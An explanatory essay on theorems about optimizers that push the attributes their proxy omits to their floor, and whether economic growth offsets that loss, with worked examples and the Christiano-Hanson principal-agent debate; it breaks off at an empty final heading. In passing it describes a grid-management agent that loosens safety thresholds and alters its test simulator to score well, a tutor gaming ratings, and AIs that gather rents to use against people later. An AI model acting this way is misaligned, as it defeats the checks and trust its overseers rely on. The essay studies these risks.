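# Economic growth and the results on attributes that an optimizer's objective leaves out

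## What do the results on omitted attributes show, and what do they assume?

An optimizer is any system that changes the world to raise the value of some objective. The objective is usually a simplified stand-in for what people want. For example, schools track test scores, governments track gross domestic product (GDP), and video sites rank clips by watch time. Economists describe the resulting problem with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. AI safety researchers study a more precise version of the problem, in which an extremely capable optimizer pursues an objective that counts only some of the many features of the world that people value. They ask what happens to the features that the objective omits.

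The proofs show that, under fairly general conditions, an optimizer pushes each attribute its objective omits to the lowest value it can take. They assume a fixed stock of resources. Production has grown for more than two centuries, and advanced AI could make it grow far faster, so the results apply to the future only to the extent that some form of them holds when the stock grows.

### The model and its corner

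The standard model comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020). It describes a state of the world by a list of numbers, one for each *attribute*, meaning a feature that people value. *True utility*, written U, is a single score for the whole list, and it goes up whenever any attribute goes up. No designer can write U down in full, so the designer gives the optimizer a *proxy*, an objective that counts some attributes and ignores the rest, which are the *omitted attributes*. Each attribute has a *floor*, a value below which it cannot fall.

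A constraint function, C, represents limited resources and is higher for states that require more of them. A state is possible only if C is zero or less, and C rises with every attribute because more of any attribute uses more resources. The states that meet this constraint and keep every attribute at or above its floor make up the *feasible set*. Its outer edge is the production possibility frontier of economics textbooks, where more of one attribute requires less of another. The optimizer starts from today's state and can take any route through the feasible set, provided that the proxy ends up as high as possible.

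Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a site that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100 in the model. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder, and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers tell the system to maximize revenue and engagement quality. True utility rises, levels off and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern for every other pair the designers might have chosen.

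Suppose the site begins with revenue and engagement quality at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each. The squares add up to 90, which is within the limit of 100, and true utility, the sum of all four attributes, is 18. If the system moves all four to 5, a proxy that adds only revenue and engagement quality rises from 6 to 10, and true utility reaches its maximum of 20. But the proxy can rise further and, if no attribute can fall below zero, peaks when revenue and engagement quality are at about 7.07 each and diversity and well-being are at zero. True utility is then about 14.1, well below the initial 18.

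Theorem 1 generalizes this outcome. If the proxy rises with each attribute it counts, and the optimizer settles on a final state, then every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. This state is called the *corner*, where all resources go to the attributes the proxy counts.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the optimizer had settled on a state in which some omitted attribute, say diversity, was still above its floor. Lowering diversity slightly would free some of the budget, because the cost C rises with every attribute, and it would leave the proxy unchanged, because the proxy ignores diversity. The optimizer could then spend the freed budget on revenue, which the proxy counts. C is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, so a small enough increase in revenue would fit within the budget. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy value, so the optimizer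 could not have settled on the original one. A thorough optimizer therefore lowers every omitted attribute to its floor.

The argument assumes only that the omitted attribute draws on the same budget as something the proxy counts, and that more of what the proxy counts always raises its value. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the machine learning conference that published *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, complained that the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work". The reviewer restated the theorem in words, saying that if going further in one direction always makes more room in the others, an optimal agent will go as far in that direction as it can. This restatement is fair, and it shows where the theorem applies. The theorem does not cover, for example, a forest that filters the water a factory needs, because an optimizer that counted only the factory's output would have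 some reason to leave part of the forest standing.

### When is the corner a bad place to be?

Theorem 1 identifies the optimizer's final state but does not show whether that state is bad for people. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this state may not even be suboptimal. The philosopher Sven Neth gives a simple example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). Suppose two attributes, x and y, can sum to at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy counts only y. If neither attribute can fall below zero, the optimizer ends with y at 5 and x at 0. True utility is then 10, its maximum, so leaving x out of the proxy does no harm.

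Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives a condition under which optimizing an incomplete proxy does cause harm. If the condition holds, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually bring true utility down to any given level or lower, provided an omitted attribute can fall low enough. If the condition fails, they can construct a proxy and an optimization path on which true utility keeps returning to some fixed level, no matter how far the optimizer goes.

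The condition concerns the states that C allows, setting the floors aside for the moment. For any chosen level of true utility, the allowed states at or above that level must form a *compact* set, which for sets of this kind means that the set includes its own edge and does not extend to infinity. Anyone who kept changing the world in one direction would therefore eventually reach states that C rules out or that are worse than the chosen level. Neth's example with x + 2y fails this test, because giving up two units of x for each extra unit of y leaves true utility unchanged and lowers C, so the exchange can continue without end. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds when each further unit of an attribute adds less and less utility relative to what it adds to C, with the ratio shrinking towards zero, provided among other things that U and C are sums of separate terms for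 the separate attributes.

The proof builds on the exchange in Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy score among the feasible states at least as good as the chosen level. If the floor leaves room, the optimizer can lower an omitted attribute from that state and raise the score further. The optimizer must finish in a state with a score at least that high, and every such feasible state is worse than the chosen level. The content site cannot show an unlimited loss. The square of diversity grows again below zero, so making diversity negative would use up budget instead of freeing it, and the loss stops at 14.1.

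Neth raises two objections to Theorem 2, and both are sound. One is that it depends on low floors, which the world may not have. He imagines a society that cares about happiness, x, and beauty, y, with true utility x + y, floors at zero, and the constraint that 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. Its best state has both at about 3.32. An optimizer that counts only happiness takes happiness to about 4.25 and beauty to zero. True utility then falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the society started with 3 of each, but rises slightly, from 4, if it started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, and the poorer society avoids a loss because beauty cannot go below zero. Theorem 2 therefore establishes how bad things would get if the floors were low enough, but not whether optimization does any damage in the world as it is.

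Neth's other objection is that compactness excludes every utility function that is bounded below, meaning every view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state is worse than some level m, then the set of feasible states at least as good as m includes every feasible state. With the floors set aside, these states extend to minus infinity, so the set cannot be compact. Yet an optimizer can plainly ruin things even if there is a limit to how bad they can get. Neth adds that unbounded utility functions also cause trouble in the theory of decision under uncertainty.

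He replaces compactness with two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds when every feasible state that is best by true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Given Theorem 1, this implies that the optimizer's final state is not the best one available. The conclusion is modest, because a state can fall short of the best and still be much better than the present, as in the society that started with 2 of each.

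*Actual Balance* holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. Combined with Theorem 1, it implies that a proxy optimizer that runs to the end leaves people worse off than if it had never started. The society with 3 of each satisfies Actual Balance, because its utility is already 6 and could be at most 4.25 with beauty at zero. The condition depends only on which states are better, not on how much better they are, so it applies equally to utility functions with and without a lower limit.

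Actual Balance is easy to believe for some attributes, such as breathable air, and much harder to believe for others. A person could reasonably accept the loss of all variety in street furniture in return for a cure for cancer. But the condition requires only one omitted attribute of the first kind, and a proxy simple enough for an engineer to write down has very likely left one out. Neth also notes that the results describe only where the optimizer finishes. Without further assumptions about its route, we can't derive how soon the decline begins. True utility may rise for a long while first, or fall from the outset.

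### Proxies that count everything

Including every attribute in the proxy may not be enough, because, as Neth points out, the proxy can still give some of them the wrong weight. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) analyze this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Their proxies rise with every attribute that people value and differ from true utility only in the rates at which they trade one attribute for another. If true utility is 2a + b, for instance, the proxy might be a + 2b.

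Cross and colleagues prove that the danger depends on the worst point of the frontier, meaning the state on it that people like least. There is always some proxy that rewards every attribute and is highest at exactly that state, and enough optimization of that proxy will bring the state about. Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant on a budget, with an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals but leave diners less satisfied. At least one proxy that rewards both is highest at the end of the frontier where the kitchen serves as many meals as possible and customer satisfaction is zero.

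This result is weaker than Theorem 1. An optimizer whose proxy omits something goes to the corner whatever the details of the proxy, whereas Cross and colleagues show only that some badly weighted proxies lead to disaster, and they do not estimate how likely training is to produce one. The optimizer at least ends on the frontier and so wastes nothing, and it can reach the worst state in the feasible set only if that set has a rather unnatural shape. Still, listing every attribute clearly does not guarantee safety. Like the work on omission, their theorem assumes that the set of feasible attribute values is bounded, so there is a limit to how much of anything the world can hold.

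### The fixed budget

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the limit is a single function, C, that never changes. The model's time variable tracks only the optimizer's progress through the feasible set, which stays fixed. In the content site example, the assumption is that the limit stays at 100.

Each of the results depends on a fixed set of feasible states. The proof of Theorem 1 compares the optimizer's final state with another state from the same feasible set. Theorem 2 holds because the constraint eventually makes it impossible to raise some attributes without lowering others. Neth defines Actual Balance by reference to every state that is feasible under one given cost function, which he introduces to represent finite resources.

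The remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose also suit a static world. One is to forbid the optimizer to change any omitted attribute. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that if the proxy ignores the height of a growing tree, the optimizer would have to keep cutting the tree back to its original height. The other remedy is for people to keep revising the proxy as conditions change, but this is guaranteed to improve outcomes only if the optimizer changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react.

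### The growth objection

The most serious objection to these results starts from the fact that the constraints on an economy change. A proxy that is already on the frontier can rise under a fixed budget only if something else falls, but when the budget grows, everything can rise together. If the content site's limit rises from 100 to 400, for example, it can have 10 of each attribute instead of 5. As long as growth continues, no one is forced to trade revenue against well-being.

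*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* makes a similar case about conflict between people or states over resources. When two parties divide a fixed total, one can gain only if the other loses. The essay considers a thousandfold increase in the total, which AI might bring about. A party whose share fell from a half to a tenth would still have 200 times what it had before, and little reason to fight over the rest. Similarly, an attribute that receives a tiny share of an enormous budget may reach a far higher level than one that receives a fair share of a small budget. The essay makes exceptions for relative status, where growth only partly eases conflict, and for power over other people, which it treats as a continuing problem.

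A more positive version is that wealth tends to bring the other things people value. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in Cato Unbound (2019) that a wealthier society "carries along many other plural values": it produces more creativity, gives more people access to it, and tends to have kinder and more tolerant relations at work. He concludes that people who value many things have even more reason to want growth than people who care only about happiness. If he is right, some omitted attributes increase with output instead of competing with it for resources, so the premise that every attribute uses up budget is false for them.

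Someone who presses the growth objection can even concede that the optimizer goes to the corner. For the society that starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, the corner is worth 4.25 when the limit is 20, which is less than the 6 it started with. Once the limit grows past 65, the corner is worth more than 6. Beauty is still at zero, but the society is better off by its own standards than it was at the start, so Actual Balance fails. In its strongest form, the objection is that the results describe a division of scarce resources, that growth can lift the omitted attributes along with the counted ones, and that where it doesn't, the gains elsewhere may become large enough to make up for the loss.

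That last step depends on true utility being a plain sum, so that enough happiness can compensate for a complete absence of beauty. If people accept nothing as compensation for losing some attribute, no budget is large enough. The earlier steps also have a gap, because growth makes room for more diversity on the content site but gives an optimizer that ignores diversity no reason to provide it. The exchange in the proof of Theorem 1 works with a limit of 400 just as it did with 100. The parties in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* can insist on a share of the gains, but by definition nothing in the optimizer's objective represents an omitted attribute. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) studies an economy in which machines do all the work and capital keeps accumulating, and it still lists an AI whose idea of human consumption is too narrow among the routes to catastrophe.

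So far AI has enlarged the budget very little. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate, in November, that building and equipping data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Including the stock market boom that came with it, the effect was about 0.6 percent. The effect is small relative to the spending because the United States imports most of the equipment. These figures cover only the effect of higher demand, which can put idle workers and machines to use or temporarily push output above its sustainable level. They leave out any increase in what the economy is able to produce, and only that increase would move C. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity a little, and calls the signs "debatable and not large". He also warns that his estimate comes from a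 single model.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Board reached a similar view of productivity after reviewing the evidence available up to about the middle of 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth was small so far, and that the recent pickup was probably due to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. The thousandfold expansion is a supposition about the future, as is the growth of 20 to 30 percent a year that Growiec and Prettner consider possible once machines can do every job.

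## Where does a proxy optimizer end up when the feasible set grows?

The growth objection is easier to assess if we replace the model's fixed limit with a budget, R, that can rise over time. A state is then feasible if its cost is at most R and every attribute is at or above its floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell hold the limit fixed, as does Neth, so the growing-budget calculations here are illustrations that follow from the published definitions but appear in neither work.

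### The corner at every budget

The exchange in the proof of Theorem 1 works for any limit R, so a full optimizer, meaning one that reaches the highest available proxy value, always ends up at the corner. Growth moves the corner outward, but the whole increase goes to the counted attributes.

Growth can make it more attractive to trade omitted attributes for counted ones. In the original proof, the optimizer spends the freed budget once. If it can invest that budget at 5 percent a year, each unit it takes from an omitted attribute today becomes more than 11 units for the counted ones after fifty years. A patient optimizer would then have a reason to cut the omitted attributes early, except where they help produce the growth.

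Neth's example society starts with 3 each of happiness, x, and beauty, y, for a utility of 6. Its constraint is now 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ R. At the corner, beauty is zero and happiness is log₂(R − 1), because zero beauty still uses one unit of the budget (2⁰ = 1). The best state splits the budget evenly, so happiness and beauty are each log₂(R/2). Each doubling of R therefore adds two points of utility to the best state and about one point to the corner.

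Neth defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the utility of the best feasible state minus the utility of the state where the proxy is highest. *Actual proxy loss* is the utility of the starting state minus the utility of the state where the proxy is highest, so a negative value means people have gained.

| Budget R | Utility at the corner | Utility in the best state | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
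|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.25 | 6.64 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 65 | 6.00 | 10.04 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 9.96 | 17.93 | 8.0 | −4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 37.86 | 17.9 | −13.9 |

Actual Balance fails at budgets of 65 and above, as the growth objection predicts. Minimal Balance still holds, because the best state includes some beauty at every budget in the table. As the budget grows, people become better off, but the gap between what they have and the best they could have had also grows.

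Neth uses ideal proxy loss to decide whether to find and maximize the true utility function, which is worthwhile if it requires giving up less utility than the loss. In this example, growth strengthens the case for doing so. If learning what people value required giving up 3 points of utility, it would not be worthwhile at a budget of 20 but would be well worth it at 1,000.

### Better off compared with what?

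If we measure from the starting state, we credit the optimizer with all of the growth. That is fair only if the growth would not have happened without it. Otherwise, we should compare the outcome with the state people would have reached by themselves. The society with 3 of each uses 16 of its 20 units of budget. If it had kept using four fifths of a growing budget, evenly divided, its utility at a budget of 65 would have been about 9.4. Against that baseline, the corner's utility of 6 is a loss of 3.4, and the corner is worse at every budget from 20 upward. Much of the growth objection therefore depends on the causal claim that the optimizer makes the world richer.

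Trade economists have long separated two effects of growth in a distorted economy. *The Generalized Theory of Distortions and Welfare* (Bhagwati, 1969) considers countries that grow while a market failure or bad policy keeps them from their best state. The net effect is the gain that growth would have brought under the best policy, minus any increase in the loss from the distortion. That increase can be larger than the gain. In an example Bhagwati first published in 1958, growth lowers a country's export prices relative to its import prices so much that the country ends up poorer than before. Economists call this immiserizing growth.

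The same subtraction works for the proxy optimizer. When the budget rises from 20 to 65, the best state improves by 3.4 points and the ideal proxy loss rises by 1.6, so people at the corner gain the difference, 1.8. With a single counted attribute and fixed floors, growth cannot make people at the corner worse off, because they get more happiness and no less beauty. Bhagwati's general remedy is a policy that directly targets the source of the distortion. Here that would mean changing the proxy, because a larger budget does not correct it.

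A growing budget also weakens one of the safeguards Neth considers most plausible. He suggests people let an optimizer run until they notice things getting worse, then stop it and look for a better proxy. Suppose the budget starts at 20 and doubles every period, and the optimizer spends all of it while lowering beauty by half a point a period. Utility starts at 6.6 and rises every period, to 7.6, 8.2 and eventually 10.3, when beauty reaches zero after six doublings. People watching for a decline would never see one, although by then the best available state has a utility of 18.6. Neth already warns that people may struggle to tell what is causing a change in true utility. Steady growth makes this especially hard because the real improvement it brings hides the damage.

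### What can make up for a lost attribute?

The break-even budget of 65 assumes that true utility is a plain sum, so the hundredth unit of happiness is worth as much as the first. If each attribute instead contributes its square root, the starting state scores about 3.46, and happiness alone has to reach 12 to match it, which requires a budget of 4,097. If each attribute's contribution has a ceiling, as with x/(1 + x), which is always below 1, the starting state scores 1.5 and the corner scores less than 1 at any budget. Whether and how quickly growth makes up for the loss therefore depends on how fast extra units of what the proxy counts lose their value to people.

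If true utility is x times y, the corner has zero utility at any budget. The start has a utility of 9, and the best state at a budget of 65 has a utility of about 25. Actual Balance always holds in this case, and Theorem 1 still applies because its proof requires only that the proxy rise with happiness.

Economists know this case from the study of pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) describe a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job without any of the unmeasured qualities is worth nothing. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, draws all the contractor's attention away from those qualities. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor does not mind risk. This works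 because the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it as the homeowner likes. A richer homeowner who offered a bigger bonus would still get a job worth nothing.

Growth reduces how much happiness the society must give up to restore an omitted attribute. Restoring beauty from zero to its starting level of 3 would take 0.66 points of happiness at a budget of 20, 0.17 at 65 and about 0.01 at 1,000. But a full optimizer that counts only happiness will not make this trade at any of these budgets.

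A proxy that gives beauty a very small weight, such as x + 0.01y, has the same result as one that omits beauty when the budget is small, but a very different result when the budget is large. At a budget of 20, it sends beauty to zero. Once the budget passes 101, more happiness uses so much of the budget that the optimizer does better by adding a little beauty. At a budget of 1,000, beauty is 3.3, above where it started, and true utility is 13.3, compared with 10 under the proxy that omits beauty. This result depends on each further unit of an attribute using more of the budget than the last. If every unit of happiness or beauty took one unit of budget, the optimizer would never add any beauty at a weight of 0.01.

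### Floors that fall

In these calculations, beauty can't fall below zero in either the poor society or the rich one, which limits the harm an optimizer can do. Some attributes surely do have a fixed minimum, since no fish population can be smaller than zero. But how much an optimizer can harm people's health, safety or freedom depends on its power, which tends to grow with the budget.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models this dependence. It compares a humanoid robot that moves at random with a superintelligent one that maximizes a random objective. The first falls over and does little harm. The second rearranges the world to suit its objective, and very few of the possible arrangements are good for people. In another example, a software agent runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages. Most outages are protective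 shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator that tests its code. An incompetent agent could hardly get a code change accepted, so the severity of the possible blackout depends on the agent's skill.

To represent this in the example, let the floor of beauty drop by one point with each doubling of R, starting from zero at a budget of 20. With each doubling, the optimizer adds about one point of happiness and removes one point of beauty. Utility at the corner rises from 4.25 and levels off at about 4.32, so it never returns to 6. If the floor drops by half a point per doubling, utility returns to 6 at a budget of about 205 instead of 65. If the floor drops by two points, utility falls by about one point per doubling, a version of Bhagwati's immiserizing growth. The outcome depends on whether the worst possible damage increases faster than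 the counted attributes improve, which the theorems don't determine.

### Compactness and a budget without limit

Theorem 2 depends on the compactness condition and on an omitted attribute that can fall low enough. In the example, the compactness condition holds at every finite budget, but growth lowers the level that the attribute must be able to reach. For the corner to be worse than the start, the floor of beauty must lie below 2 when the budget is 20, below 0 when it is 65, and below about −4 when it is 1,000. This threshold drops by roughly one point each time the budget doubles. The theorem, though still true, therefore eventually stops applying if the floors stay fixed, but it may apply indefinitely if they fall at least as fast as the threshold.

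If R has no limit, the condition fails. Happiness and beauty can rise together forever, so the states at or above a given level of utility extend to infinity. The proxy has no highest value, so the optimizer never settles, and Theorem 1, which assumes that it does, no longer applies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require such an optimizer only to raise the proxy beyond every bound. It could do that while raising beauty or leaving it at zero.

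A growing economy's budget is finite on every date, even if it eventually passes any given figure. An optimizer that keeps up with the growth is therefore at the corner of each date's feasible set. Only resources that were unlimited at a single date would remove the pressure on the omitted attributes.

### Does the order matter?

In the model, a society that optimizes first and then grows ends in the same place as one that grows first. At a budget of 65, both have 6 points of happiness and no beauty, but they get there by different paths. If the optimizer runs to the end at a budget of 20, people fall from 6 to 4.25 and then climb slowly back as the budget grows. If they grow first and divide the budget well, they reach 10.04 and then fall to 6 when the optimizer runs.

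The second society would need much more growth to make up for its loss. A society in its best state at budget R₀ breaks even at the corner only when the budget reaches (R₀/2)² + 1. That requires about a fivefold increase from a budget of 20, a sixteenfold increase from 65, and a 250-fold increase from 1,000. The richer and better balanced a society is when it hands over to the optimizer, the harder it is for later growth to make up for the loss.

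The order of growth and optimization matters more when some losses are permanent. The model lets the optimizer, or anyone who corrects it, move freely through the feasible set, so beauty that has fallen to zero can be restored, unlike an extinct species. Suppose people discover the mistake when the budget is 65. If beauty can be restored, a better proxy takes them from 6 to 10.04. Otherwise they stay at 6, and the ideal proxy loss of 4 becomes permanent. This favors growing first, though that may not be possible if the optimizer is the source of the growth.

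### An optimizer that has not finished

No real optimizer has driven everything it ignores to the floor. Until one does, whether an omitted attribute gains or loses resources depends on whether the total grows faster than the attribute's share shrinks. The resources it receives equal the total multiplied by its share, so their growth rate is approximately the sum of the growth rates of the total and the share. A full optimizer cuts the share to the lowest level the floor permits, and then a larger total no longer helps.

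Suppose an economy grows by 5 percent a year and the share spent on parks shrinks by 3 percent a year. After twenty years, the economy is 2.65 times as large, the share is 54 percent of what it was, and spending on parks has risen by 44 percent. If the share shrinks by 8 percent a year instead, spending on parks falls by half over the same period. Faster growth does not guarantee that spending on parks will rise, because a more capable optimizer may also move money away from parks faster. If AI made the economy grow by 25 percent a year and the share shrank by 30 percent a year, then after ten years the economy would be about nine times as large and spending on parks would be about a quarter of its starting level.

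The first half of the growth objection is right about optimizers that reallocate slowly. In Neth's example, the society initially spends 8 of its 20 units on beauty, or 40 percent. With a budget of 1,000 units, it could buy the same amount with 0.8 percent. But as Neth observes, Theorem 1 does not show how fast the optimizer approaches the corner, so we cannot use the theory to determine whether the budget will grow faster than beauty's share shrinks.

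Some attributes have a fixed total, so economic growth can't make up for a smaller share. If a region has 100 kilometers of coast and the part open to the public shrinks from 40 percent to 30 percent, the public loses 10 kilometers, whether the economy has stagnated or doubled.

Marklund and colleagues prove that people can benefit from deliberately limiting how far an agent optimizes a proxy. They suggest that specifying one acceptable course of events for a software agent might take terabytes of information. Since most particular courses turn out to be unattainable, a designer would need to list perhaps millions or billions of them to describe a safe objective in full. With much less information than that, a sufficiently capable agent brings about a catastrophe. Yet they show that for any amount of information above zero, some proxy, optimized to a limited degree, leaves people better off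 than an agent that acts without any knowledge of the world or of what people want. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It requires that some of the best uninformed ways of acting turn out better than others, so that a little information can help in choosing among them.

The main theorem unrealistically assumes that learning how good one outcome is tells the agent nothing about how good any other is. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes are grouped and all outcomes in a group are equally good, but they argue that this grouping is unlikely to make the task manageable. Goldilocks' Law shows that a safe setting exists but not how to find it.

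In the formula behind Goldilocks' Law, the agent weighs its expected proxy reward, multiplied by a number for optimization pressure, against a penalty for departing from its default behavior. If growth multiplies every proxy reward by ten, the effect is the same as multiplying the pressure by ten. The same limit on optimization pressure could therefore be about right in a poor world and far too weak in a rich one.

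### Growth that favors what people can measure

A rise in R makes room for every attribute equally, but growth from AI may favor the attributes that are easier to measure. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect "measurability-biased technical change". In their model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of any task that people can reduce to a metric, while the cost of checking the results depends on scarce human time and experience. Agents therefore produce more and more output that scores well on every measure but fails to serve its unmeasured purpose. For instance, an AI tutor can earn high satisfaction ratings by giving students the answers.

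Catalini and colleagues model the volume of unverified, misaligned output as (1 − τ)(1 − s)L, where L is the amount of work that agents do, s is the share of it that people can verify, and τ is how well the agents' aims match human intent, from 0 to 1. For illustration, if τ is 0.9 and s is 0.8, this output is 2 percent of the agents' work. If L then grows tenfold while τ falls to 0.8 and s to 0.5, the output becomes fifty times as large. If it grows faster than productivity, measured GDP can rise sharply while the surplus left for human consumption shrinks. If verification keeps pace, Catalini and colleagues expect growth that covers the cost of the agents and still allows a large rise in consumption.

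In Neth's example, if growth is biased so that the budget stays at 20 and only happiness becomes cheaper, a perfect planner would hold beauty at 3.32 and take all the gains as happiness. The mild consequence is that the ideal proxy loss stays at 2.4 instead of rising, so people at the corner fall no further behind what was possible. They get back to 6 once the cost of happiness has dropped by about 70 percent. The severe consequence is that even someone who counted beauty fully would not provide more of it, however far this growth goes.

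When production needs two inputs, growth can reduce the output of an omitted good. Suppose that each unit of a counted good takes two machines and one worker, and each unit of an omitted good takes one machine and two workers. With 30 machines and 30 workers, all in use, the economy can make 10 units of each. If it gains 15 machines and still uses all its machines and workers, it makes 20 units of the counted good and only 5 of the omitted one, because the workers needed to run the new machines come from the omitted good's sector. Trade economists established the general result in the 1950s. At constant relative prices, growth in one input expands the sector that depends on it most and shrinks the other in absolute terms. The shift is smaller if the scarcer good becomes more expensive, as the output of slow-growing sectors tends to, but this can't happen if the good has no price.

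All this assumes that the omitted attribute competes with the counted ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best incentives depend on this assumption, using the example of teachers who teach both basic skills, which tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which tests don't. If the two tasks do not interact, a school can set the reward for test scores without regard to higher-order thinking. If more effort on one task makes effort on the other harder, the school should reward test scores less, and in some cases penalize them. If work on one makes work on the other easier, it should reward test scores more. Schools can also have different teachers cover the two tasks at different times of day, so that rewarding one no longer draws effort from the other.

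An omitted attribute with a separate budget is likewise safe from the exchange in Theorem 1, because lowering it frees nothing the optimizer can use. An attribute that helps produce what the proxy measures is safer still, up to the point where more of it no longer raises the proxy. Growth can remove both kinds of protection. Preserving salt flats interfered with very little until battery makers wanted the lithium beneath them. A mine owner who cares only about output has good reason to keep the miners healthy until machines do the mining.

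## Do losses to misdirected AI grow faster or slower than output?

Growth can make up for the damage a proxy optimizer does only if the damage grows more slowly than the benefits. If AI systems misdirect a tenth of what they produce at every scale, a hundredfold increase in output leaves people with a hundred times as much. If the misdirected part grows faster than the whole, more AI eventually leaves people with less. The theorems on omitted attributes don't show which will happen. Economists and AI researchers have argued about it since 2019, mostly in terms of *agents*, who act on someone else's behalf, and *principals*, who hire them.

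### Getting what people measure

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, started the argument with an essay about goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is harder, because there is no quick way to test whether the help succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the existing gap in how well people achieve the two kinds of goal.

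People will give AI systems proxies for goals that are hard to measure, and over time the proxies will diverge from what people wanted. Companies that pursue profit as a measure of value to customers will end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces that aim to reduce complaints will create a false sense of security. For a while people will notice and fix the proxies, but as the economy becomes harder to understand, fixing them will itself require trial and error by machines, aimed at another measurable target. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they "really will be getting richer for a while". States that slow down will fall behind, and human reasoning will gradually lose its influence over where society goes.

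### Hanson's scaling argument

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this fear does not fit what economists know about agents. An agent who knows or does things the principal can't see may earn more than the principal would otherwise have to pay, an extra that economists call *agency rent*. The principal may also get less of what it wanted. Hanson thinks both losses grow roughly in line with activity, so when people do twice as much and get about twice the value from it, they also lose about twice as much through imperfect agents. More capable AI would then increase both the losses and what people keep.

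Agents are harder to manage when their actions are hidden, their results are noisy, or they can coordinate with each other. According to Hanson, the principal-agent literature has not found that they are harder to manage when they are more intelligent. Most models already assume perfectly rational agents and typically predict modest losses. His example is a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a monarch, who needs advisers to manage a fortune or a kingdom. Hanson thinks it is far from obvious that the child does worse by choosing smarter advisers, or when the whole pool of advisers becomes smarter, and he suspects the opposite. He thinks anyone who expects AI to be radically different has to supply the argument.

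Christiano answered that the child loses out when the king next door gets much smarter advisers. To keep up, the child has to defer more and more to the advisers at home, and eventually the competition becomes too complex for the child to follow. This is a good argument about control, and it explains why the child can't send the advisers away. It doesn't show that losses grow faster than output, since the kingdom may be getting richer throughout. Christiano thinks AI will probably raise people's absolute wealth, but worries about their share of influence over the future.

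He also argued that the standard models make the principal as clever as the agent, a point that bears more directly on scaling. A principal who can't follow the agent's reasoning is in much the same position as one whose agent hides information, and Hanson himself lists hidden information as a source of trouble. Hanson replied that some models do pair a limited principal with a fully rational agent without producing huge rents, and he asked for a concrete model that does produce them.

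### What the principal-agent models can show

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, searched at length for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent. They also spoke with several contract theorists, but found only two such papers. They don't explain how they searched, so they may have missed some. They also found that a small change in how a principal-agent model turns effort into results can completely change the best contract. Results about salespeople and managers are therefore weak evidence about AI.

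A larger gap is that nearly all the models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take. Carlier and Davidson borrow an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a catalyst that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Whether a model predicts this disaster depends on whether it assumes people know about the catalyst, so the result only repeats the assumption. Hanson objected that ordinary employers are often unaware of what their agents might do, and that simple models such as supply and demand are useful even when their conclusions are obvious. That is fair, but economists have data on supply and demand, and nobody has data on actions that people have not thought of.

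The models also assume that courts enforce contracts. Stuart Armstrong argued in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* that Hanson's case depends entirely on institutions or rivals being able to stop AI agents from abusing their position. Carlier and Davidson worry less about this because they expect people to stop using AIs that they can't hold to an agreement. But people would have to notice the problem while they can still stop.

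When Carlier and Davidson put Hanson's objection to Christiano, he said that his scenario doesn't need unusually large rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents for years and later use what they had gained against people's interests, and the models cover only the earning. So Hanson could be right about how losses scale while Christiano is right about the eventual outcome. Carlier and Davidson expect rents to rise if AI makes tasks more complex and monitoring harder, and to fall if many easily copied AIs compete for the same work. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) takes a more hopeful view of the existing economic tools, and argues that economists have already defined the kinds of covert behavior that AI researchers now worry about. The right definitions would help in designing safeguards, but they wouldn't show how losses scale.

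### The record of earlier tools

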